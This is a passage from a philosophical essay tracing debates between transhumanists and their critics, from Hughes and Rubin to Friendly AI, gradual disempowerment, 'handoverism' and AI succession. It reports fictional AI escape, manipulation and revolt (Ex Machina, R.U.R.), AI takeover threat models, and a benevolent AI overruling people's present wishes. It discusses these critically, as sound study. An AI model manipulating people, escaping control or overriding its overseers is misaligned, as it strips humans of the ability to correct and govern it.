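Hughes taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) predicted that biotechnology would create a new political divide between transhumanists and "bio-Luddites", a label derived from the English textile workers who smashed machines. He applied it to Kass and to left-wing critics such as the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who he thought confused technologies with the power relations around them. The label does not fit Rubin's position in 2003 well, because he had not called for limits on computers.

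Hughes (2004) developed the programme into a book, *Citizen Cyborg*, which opposes both the "technophobia" of Kass and Fukuyama and the uncritical enthusiasm of some transhumanists. It rests on the personhood view, that moral and civic status belongs to persons of any kind and not to humans as such. In the 2002 essay he had accused his opponents of treating human DNA and a beating heart as the mark of a citizen. If status depends on personhood, an enhanced human can be a citizen, and so in principle can an ape or a machine. Personhood also meets Fukuyama's demand for a quality in which people are equal, and explains why Bostrom's visitor from space has rights.

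The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) objected that babies are not persons by Hughes's standard of self-awareness, and inferred that he would "presumably" have to permit infanticide. Anyone who bases rights on self-awareness needs to answer this objection. Fukuyama has less trouble with infants because he extends rights to the whole human species.

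Hughes wanted regulation instead of bans. Transumanisti.it summarises the book's approach as making sure the technologies are safe, making them available to everyone and respecting people's right to control their own bodies. In 2002 Hughes had proposed that national health insurance should pay for enhancements and that a guaranteed income should support people who had lost their jobs to machines. He also thought a strong democratic state would have to protect posthumans from persecution by unenhanced humans, who would greatly outnumber them, whereas Rubin was concerned about how posthumans would treat humans.

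In *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, Rubin (2006) reviews *Citizen Cyborg* and three other books, and observes that all four rely on stories about disability. A device that helps a deaf person hear wins the reader's sympathy, and the transhumanist then points out that similar devices could give healthy people new powers. Rubin replies that talk of disability assumes a norm of health. Michael Chorost, who wrote one of the books, was glad that his cochlear implant brought his hearing closer to normal, and did not complain that he still could not hear what dogs and whales hear. Rubin argues that if we can use a norm of health to decide when to welcome a technology, we could also use it to decide when to refuse one.

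Rubin shows that helping the disabled does not by itself justify enhancing everyone else, but he does not show that enhancement is wrong. His argument could show that if deafness were bad because it falls short of a norm. But a transhumanist can say that deafness is bad because it cuts people off from conversation and music, and that a new sense would be worth having if it opened up something as good.

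Rubin has a better answer to the claim that safety and access are the main problems. The technologist Ramez Naam expected prices to fall, as they had for laser eye surgery, and Hughes preferred government action. Rubin says few people would wait for a treatment to get cheaper when their lives depended on it. He also asks whether satisfying some desires would make us worse, and whether some powers are so destructive that a wise society would not develop them. Hughes had written that an artificial conscience might come with settings for Islamic law or for the selfishness Ayn Rand preached. "Death Camp Guard apparently escapes his notice," Rubin remarks. This is a little unfair, since Hughes's 2002 essay did discuss terrorist and military uses and wanted governments to guard against them. But an agency that considered only whether an implant was safe for its user and whether everyone could afford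 it would have to approve one with a death camp guard setting.

Rubin thinks the usual assurance that nobody will be allowed to harm anyone else assumes "a human equality and solidarity" that would no longer exist. He blames the movement's "extreme libertarianism", which does not describe Hughes, who wanted redistribution. Hughes had complained in 2002 that most transhumanists until very recently had been libertarians, although in Dvorsky (2012), *J. Hughes on democratic transhumanism, personhood, and AI*, he said that most now leaned left. Hughes's programme does not quite remove the problem, because although public insurance could offer everyone the same enhancements, he also wanted people to be free to refuse them, and those who refused would fall behind.

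### Plastic World

In 2008 the President's Council published essays by Bostrom and Rubin side by side in *Human Dignity and Bioethics*. Bostrom's *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008) is mainly about dignity as a kind of excellence. Bostrom borrowed this account from Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher who associated dignity with composure, restraint and a quiet defiance of the world. Kolnai found dignity in cats, elephants and the plateau of Old Castile as well as in people.

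Bostrom thinks that enhancement could increase or reduce dignity. Better self-control would probably increase it, whereas much greater compassion might disturb a person's composure. He thinks motives matter too, and sees nothing dignified in taking a drug because of a slick advertisement or refusing one out of thoughtless prejudice. He tells critics who fear a loss of dignity that there may be "more distance to rise than to fall", since many people now spend four or five hours a day watching television.

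At the end of the essay he imagines a "plastic world", whose inhabitants can change their bodies, moods and surroundings at will. Once they have dealt with suffering and injustice, they could attend to what he calls quiet values, such as the dignity of a redwood forest. By choosing to respect these values, they would accept limits on what they do and so keep their own dignity, which he calls "a dignity of the strong".

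Rubin's *Commentary on Bostrom* argues that Kolnai would have been appalled. Kolnai thought dignity lay mostly in how we bear what we have not chosen, and the inhabitants of Plastic World choose nearly everything. Rubin also doubts that they would keep restraining themselves. H. G. Wells had imagined godlike physiques in a mechanised future, and George Orwell replied that people with no need of strength would more likely become "little fat men". Rubin says we could all exercise, but most of us look for a pill instead. Restraint in Plastic World might survive only as a spectator sport, which he calls "dignity games".

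Rubin misreads Bostrom in places. He says that Bostrom expects posthumans to be "Bayesian rationalists" without convictions, but Bostrom uses the phrase when discussing modern culture, and worries that such a person has surrendered some autonomy to an algorithm. Rubin also criticizes Bostrom by citing Kolnai's warning that a rationally redesigned world would leave no room for heroic virtue. But Bostrom quotes the same warning, and Plastic World is his attempt to answer it. Its inhabitants would still face limits they had not chosen, since they would compete for resources and could not make others love them. Even if Kolnai would have hated Plastic World, he might have been wrong.

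Rubin's best point does not depend on Kolnai. He says a king who shows mercy may be obeying his religion or the demands of his place in a social hierarchy, or may simply be prudent because he does not know what tomorrow will bring. Rubin says that Bostrom "never worries" about what would give the strong in Plastic World a similar reason to hold back, which is not quite true. In a footnote, Bostrom admits that the inhabitants might ignore the quiet values, but he says only that an ideal moral agent would heed them. This gives us no reason to expect posthumans to be good. They might show restraint toward one another because other posthumans could retaliate, but ordinary humans could not.

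### The Futurisms exchange

In 2010 Hughes was writing a series of essays on tensions within transhumanism, and Rubin responded on Futurisms, a blog run by The New Atlantis. Hughes wanted transhumanists to reaffirm equal rights for all persons, but he also wrote that rights are "social agreements, shifting daily with the balance of political forces". He allowed that some values we take to be universal might be "parochially human". Rubin asked whether posthumans would then have any obligation to be nice to the remaining humans. If rights depend on agreement and the balance of forces, an agreement among posthumans might leave us out. Hughes hoped that our descendants would find better ethical models, but Rubin thought Hughes could only mean better for those descendants.

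Hughes replied in the comments that people can remain committed to reason, progress and universal rights while admitting that these ideas have a history. He understood the view that rights need moral absolutes behind them but found it unconvincing. In another post on the same New Atlantis blog, Rubin objected that Enlightenment thinkers had presented their values as simply true. He argued that anyone who gives up that claim has no rational ground for preferring those values and is left with the will to power. Hughes answered that he preferred them because they support a social order that creates more happiness, wisdom and peace than its alternatives. Rubin retorted that transhumanism now sounded like the Democratic or Republican Party, and asked his colleagues whether they should all go home.

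Hughes jokes where he could have given a good answer. People can have reasons to keep an institution that works without believing it is written into the universe, so he can explain why *we* should value equal rights. But posthumans would need a reason too, and the results he cites come from human societies. Posthumans might be just as happy and peaceful among themselves if they treated us badly. Hughes could say that they should count our happiness as much as their own, and perhaps they should. But that is a universal moral claim, and he would have to defend it as more than a social agreement.

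The personhood view does not fill this gap. It says that humans, as persons, have a claim on posthumans, which is an answer of sorts to what posthumans would owe us. But if moral status is a social agreement, as Hughes says, posthumans could change it. Rubin's preferred alternative has a similar weakness. Even if rights were part of nature and plain to everyone, posthumans might violate them, as humans often have. Something like the strong institutions that Hughes favoured would restrain posthumans, but only while those institutions were stronger than the posthumans.

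Rubin persuaded at least one transhumanist that there was a problem. The New Atlantis reported that the blogger Michael Anissimov had described a potentially serious flaw in transhumanist thinking and had said that an essay by Rubin prompted him to do so.

In *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), Kyle Munkittrick, a bioethics graduate who worked for Hughes's institute, accused Rubin of quoting Hughes selectively. Hughes had written that he would be tempted by an enlightened despot if he could convince himself that this was the only way forward, and Rubin took this as a sign of what transhumanists really wanted. Munkittrick pointed out that Hughes had rejected despotism in the same essay, and Munkittrick seems to have read the sentence correctly. His larger complaint was that he could tell what the Futurisms writers opposed but not what they supported.

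Adam Keiper, who wrote for the blog with Rubin, replied by email that they had set it up to monitor and criticise transhumanism, not to present a philosophy of their own. He said they were "more like the food critics who want to help you find a better restaurant" than chefs. This is a fair defence of much of Rubin's work, since a critic can show that a promise makes no sense without offering a better one. But it does not cover the claim that human life is worth keeping as it is, which needs an account of what is good about human life. Rubin had begun to give one in his chapter for the Council's volume, so the complaint fits the blog better than him. Rubin's colleagues made the same complaint about transhumanists. One post at The New Atlantis said that transhumanists define progress as the removal of limits and never say what the freedom is for.

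Munkittrick said that rights come from having enough mental ability to take part in a political community, and that we are right to give many animals fewer rights because they have less of this ability. If rights increase with mental ability, superior posthumans could justly give us fewer rights than they give themselves. Munkittrick could reply that everyone above a threshold has equal rights. But posthumans might run a political community too complicated for us to take part in, which would put us below the threshold.

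## Friendly AI, dependence and succession, 2011 to 2026

Rubin and Hughes had argued in 2010 about what would make powerful posthumans treat us well. For machines, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed Friendly AI, meaning AI designed from the start to be reliably benevolent towards humans. He set out a plan for it in an online book, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Rubin criticised the plan in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, a 2011 essay for The New Atlantis. He thought conscious machines might be impossible, but again his argument did not depend on that. He objected even to machines that behaved exactly as their makers hoped.

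### Teaching a machine to be good

Yudkowsky defined friendly behaviour as whatever a human would view as benevolent, and he did not require an AI's motives to resemble ours. A Friendly AI would do what people asked unless it hurt somebody else, and would cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration. He left each individual to answer harder questions about what is good. The AI would learn by asking its programmers about hypothetical scenarios and real decisions, and he thought a good enough learning system might make a formal theory of friendliness unnecessary.

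Rubin argues that this plan avoids defining friendliness but still needs a definition. If only behaviour matters, somebody has to say which behaviour is friendly, and people disagree about that. A machine that learned from its programmers would pick up the same disagreements, and he sees no reason to think programmers are especially good moral teachers. The machine might be no worse than an average person, but that is a low standard for something with so much power.

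The demand for a definition is too strong. Children learn to be kind without a definition of kindness, and today's chatbots learn ordinary manners and morals largely from examples. But somebody has to supply the examples, and where people disagree, the choice of who supplies them will often determine the answer.

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman developed the point in a response, *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a busy couple who leave a friendly robot in charge of their children. One child asks for ice cream. Yudkowsky's rule seems to allow it, since the child wants it and nobody suffers involuntary pain. But the robot knows the dangers of too much fat and sugar, and of too little fat, and the child may have skipped dinner or may be terribly sad. The robot must also decide how much force to use if he starts eating without permission. In a second case, an armed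 robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting the gunman. Someone will be hurt whether or not the robot shoots, and the rule gives no way to choose who.

A human babysitter can look after a child without settling the science of nutrition, and can always phone the parents. So the ice cream example does not show that a robot would make a bad babysitter. It does count against a guarantee that the robot would act friendly, and Keiper and Schulman mainly deny that such a guarantee is possible. Schulman summarised their essay on the New Atlantis blog, where he called a conscious, autonomous being that is certain to act friendly "a technical impossibility". They also held that a being without longings like ours "cannot be our friend". That may be true, but Yudkowsky was asking only for good treatment, which people often get from strangers.

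Yudkowsky had changed his proposal before any of them wrote. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agreed. This better answers the complaint that programmers would decide what is good, but it makes another of Rubin's objections more serious.

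Rubin says that if a machine really were our moral superior, we would be like children to its adult, and some of what it did for our benefit would look wrong to us. We could not tell whether it was showing "tough love" or malfunctioning. Under the 2001 definition, an act is unfriendly if people think it is, so their protests would at least count. Under the 2004 proposal, the AI serves wishes that people would have only after a good deal of improvement, and it could overrule the wishes they have now.

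We do trust people whose reasoning we cannot follow. Patients, for example, trust surgeons because they can see how earlier patients fared, but this works only where we can recognise a good result. Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would prefer a machine that people can correct even when its conclusions differ from theirs. Its superior judgment would then be advice that people could refuse. Rubin has a different objection to such a machine.

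### Čapek's robots and the argument from dependence

Rubin's illustration is *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". An island factory sells artificial workers to the whole world, and they eventually kill every human being but one. Yudkowsky thought stories about resentful robots silly, because human resentment evolved in tribal politics that no machine has been through. Rubin finds the play wiser than the theorists, because many of the people who bring about the disaster mean well. He counts five ideas of a good robot in it:

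- The factory sells robots that do what people tell them, without reward or discontent.
- Domin, the director, wants robots that will end human labour, so that people can live only to perfect themselves.
- Busman, the bookkeeper, thinks a good robot is one that customers will buy.
- Helena Glory, a visitor who later marries Domin, wants robots and humans to treat each other as equals.
- Alquist, the last survivor, finds his good robots in a couple who each offer to die so that the other may live.

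Several of these ideas help cause the catastrophe. The designers gave the robots no sense of pain, which would make them work harder, and Rubin suspects that overwork drove some of them to defiance. Helena persuaded a scientist to make a few hundred robots more human, hoping they would hate people less, and one of them started the revolt. But humanity was already dying out because women had stopped having children, which Alquist blamed on a life in which nobody had to do anything except enjoy himself.

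Rubin concludes that a moral machine is "a safe slave". He argues that owning slaves is bad for the owners' character, and worse when they no longer really control anything. "The better moral machines work, the more we will depend on them," he writes, and the more we depend on them, the more they will rule us. We already depend on cars and power stations, but cars in 2011 did not choose where their drivers went. He admits that this need not end as badly as the play does, and that such an ending may not even be the most likely.

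A play is poor evidence that leisure ruins people, and plenty of retired people live well without working. The argument is more convincing about decisions, because people who have handed over every important one get no practice in judging and will find it hard to notice when the machine goes wrong. Rubin's objections leave designers few options, since a machine that overrules us for our own good treats us as children and one that always obeys makes us slave owners. An adviser that explained itself and left the decision to us might avoid both problems, as long as we kept reading the explanations.

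Bostrom took up a related worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would live for if technology had solved every practical problem. He thinks pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake and purposes people set themselves could still make life good. Rubin had mocked a similar idea as "dignity games". Bostrom's answer is stronger than Rubin's mockery suggests, because many people already care a great deal about games, gardens and religious festivals that they take up without any practical need.

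### Artificial companions and the council of 2026

Rubin returned to humanlike robots in *Mind Games* (2017), where he wrote about the film *Ex Machina*. Nathan, a technology magnate who expects machines to replace us, builds a robot called Ava and tests her mind by seeing whether she can manipulate a young programmer into helping her escape. She does, and she kills Nathan as she escapes. Rubin observes that Nathan could have looked for gratitude or contentment instead, and that he chose deception because he knew it best in himself. Ordinary developers have milder motives, such as profit and efficiency, but those will also decide which parts of human behaviour they copy. A lonely user may then accept a partial version of a human being as the whole. Rubin thinks it bad if the machine disappoints such a user, and also bad if it never does, because the user may stop wanting anything richer.

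In *Robotic Souls* (2019), first given as a talk in 2017, Rubin suggested asking whether such robots have souls as well as whether they are conscious, though he did not say that a robot could have a soul. He borrowed from Kass's book *The Hungry Soul* and thought the older word "soul" better suited than "consciousness" to discussing freedom and what he called immortal longings.

Both essays predate ChatGPT, but the circle around The New Atlantis has since taken up much the same subject. M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called in the journal for a presidential council on AI like the bioethics council Kass once led. The White House did not form one, and in February 2026 the institute announced its own Council on AI Ethics, with Mills in charge. Its nineteen members include Schulman, now the journal's editor, but not Rubin, Kass or Fukuyama.

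Brian Boyd and two colleagues wrote the council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves*, which The New Atlantis published that summer. It credits Kass with applying to technology a view it traces to Aristotle, that the gut reactions of ordinary citizens are a worthy place to begin. But Boyd claims less for these reactions than Kass, who put the burden of proof on anyone who dismissed widespread revulsion. Boyd says that such feelings "may provoke more than they prove". The council also opposes the "transhuman or posthuman ideologies of Silicon Valley", and cites as an example Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written enthusiastically about a merger of man and machine.

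Most of the document is about chatbots and how using them affects character. Celeste, who is 66 and twice divorced, has a ChatGPT boyfriend called Max. She does not have to pick up his socks, and she can turn him off. Her son says that people grow in love by disagreeing and finding a compromise. She agrees as far as children are concerned, but says that Max is perfect for lonely people her age. Max is the machine that never disappoints, but Boyd does not say that Celeste is wrong, and the case against Max depends partly on whether she could find anyone better.

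Other cases complicate Rubin's argument about dependence. Calvin Alexander, a prisoner in Louisiana, lost his chance of a parole hearing because an algorithm gave him a risk score that nothing he did in prison could change. Hannah Simon, a blind student, found that with delivery robots and an app that describes her surroundings, she no longer had to rely on the kindness of friends or strangers. Boyd wonders what happens to a society that needs less kindness, but accepts that it would be churlish to refuse Simon the tools.

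Boyd also cites research by the AI company Anthropic on 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, during one week. About one in a few thousand had the potential to severely compromise the user's judgment, and about one in 60 showed a mild form of the problem. These rates are low, but with so many users they amount to many people. The council does not yet say which picture of a good life should guide them, though Boyd admits that it will have to "take a stand on what human excellence is".

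### Losing control by degrees

The best-known warnings about AI concern machines that fail to share our aims. Yudkowsky, who in 2001 had hoped to build a friendly AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what aims a superhuman system will have. They think such a system would probably kill us while pursuing some aim of its own, and they call for an international halt. If they are right, we will not live long enough to become dependent on moral machines. But solving their problem would not answer Rubin, because he also objects to machines that do share our aims.

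A reader of the New Atlantis blog had pointed out in a comment that Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of keeping governments friendly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why governments and markets are as friendly as they are. They think voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but a larger part is that states and companies need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI can do all this, that need disappears. They compare this to oil-rich states, which can listen less to their citizens because their revenue comes from oil.

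The change can happen without anyone planning it or any machine disobeying. Firms that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that let machines decide, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Taxing the machines and sharing out the proceeds would keep people fed, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the worse one, they cannot afford land or energy because machines make more profitable use of both. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

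This fills a gap in Rubin's argument. He had to suppose that people would neglect their responsibilities, whereas competition could take control from them even if they were vigilant and hard-working. Busman's excuse in *R.U.R.*, that demand leaves the company no choice, is close to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. But they judge a society by how well it gives people what they want, and deliberately set aside whether it is just. Rubin can object even to a society in which everyone has asked to be relieved of responsibility and is delighted with the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* also treats a comfortable loss of control as an enormous waste of human potential, and Rubin's account of responsibility helps explain why.

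*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions these gradual scenarios and points out that they each assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks more plausible now than it did in 2011, though slower progress would give institutions more time to adapt.

Alignment researchers have a good reply to Rubin. If people value running their own affairs, an AI that served them would protect that too. It could warn them when they were relying on it too much and decline to make decisions they ought to make themselves. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people should stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, answers that even this would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Even with better monitoring, many customers may still prefer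 an AI that makes the decisions they ought to make themselves.

Some people in the AI industry expect humans to give up control altogether. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by an AI, preferably a benevolent one. He did not want this outcome, but he thought it much better than everybody dying. Critics call the view that humans should hand over control "handoverism". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it.

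The dispute became public in November 2026, when Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) reported that a version of this view was common inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mowshowitz found this consistent with Amodei's other public statements, while Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta have also warned against a handover or a loss of human control.

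Rubin's 2011 argument applies directly to rule by a benevolent AI, because Rubin grants that the machine is good. Keiper and Schulman's objection does too. They feared that individual liberty would become meaningless under the "AI Nanny" that the researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed. By 2025, Fukuyama was worried about giving machines power over life and death. But these are all objections to choosing a benevolent ruler over self-government. They have little force when the alternative is extinction, as it was for Teslo's acquaintance.

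### The defenders of succession

Succession goes further than a handover, since AI would replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. In 2017 Rubin doubted that many serious AI researchers would welcome the end of humanity, though he was sure that some transhumanists would. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is a leading AI researcher who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on machines that learn by trial and error. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, he describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should embrace it with courage and pride, though he does not call for human extinction.

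In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. This is a reasonable argument that succession will happen, but it does not show that we should welcome it. Rubin had made the same reply to those who said that evolution favoured the machines. Sutton makes a better moral argument when he says that cooperation is preferable to central control based on fear, both among people and with AI. This has some force if the machines are persons, as Hughes would allow, but persons can cooperate without either side giving way to the other.

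Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast on the subject, asks which successors we should want. In *The Trajectory*, he looks for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", and calls such a being a worthy successor. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and kinds of value. Shapiro, a critic who once held similar views, takes him to mean that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026).

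Elon Musk seemed to partly endorse this idea in October 2026. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, though he did not quite say so in the post.

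The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" misleads because it picks out only those who would hand the world to a separate kind of being. Many others, Torres argues, also want posthumans to take over, but hope to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Rubin's question of whether any "we" would survive to enjoy the result is a problem for people with this hope, but not for Faggella, who can accept, as Moravec does in his more candid moments, that we will be gone.

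For him, the harder question is whose standard we would use to judge whether the successor is worthy. If we use our own, we may be judging something we do not understand, as the lemur would have been if it had judged us. But almost any successor could pass by its own standard.

Defenders can reply that a life is good or bad for whoever is living it, so joy would be good for a conscious machine, and misery bad, whether or not it shared our love or curiosity. Rubin has written that pleasure may become meaningless outside a human setting, but it is hard to see why a conscious being's happiness should depend on having humans nearby. And if we cannot judge the machines' world, we have no grounds for calling it worse than ours.

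This shows that a world of machines could be good, but not that we should make way for it. Happy machines might live alongside us, and people have children and projects they want to see continue. A family that would enjoy a house more than its owner does has no right to move in. Only someone who thinks that total happiness is all that matters can easily dismiss these objections. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some people at AI companies hold this view and might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs.

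Even the defenders of succession would need to know that the machines were conscious, because replacing humans with machines that were not would leave nobody to be happy. Fukuyama argued in 2002 that behaviour alone cannot tell us whether a machine is conscious, and nobody has since found a test that settles it.
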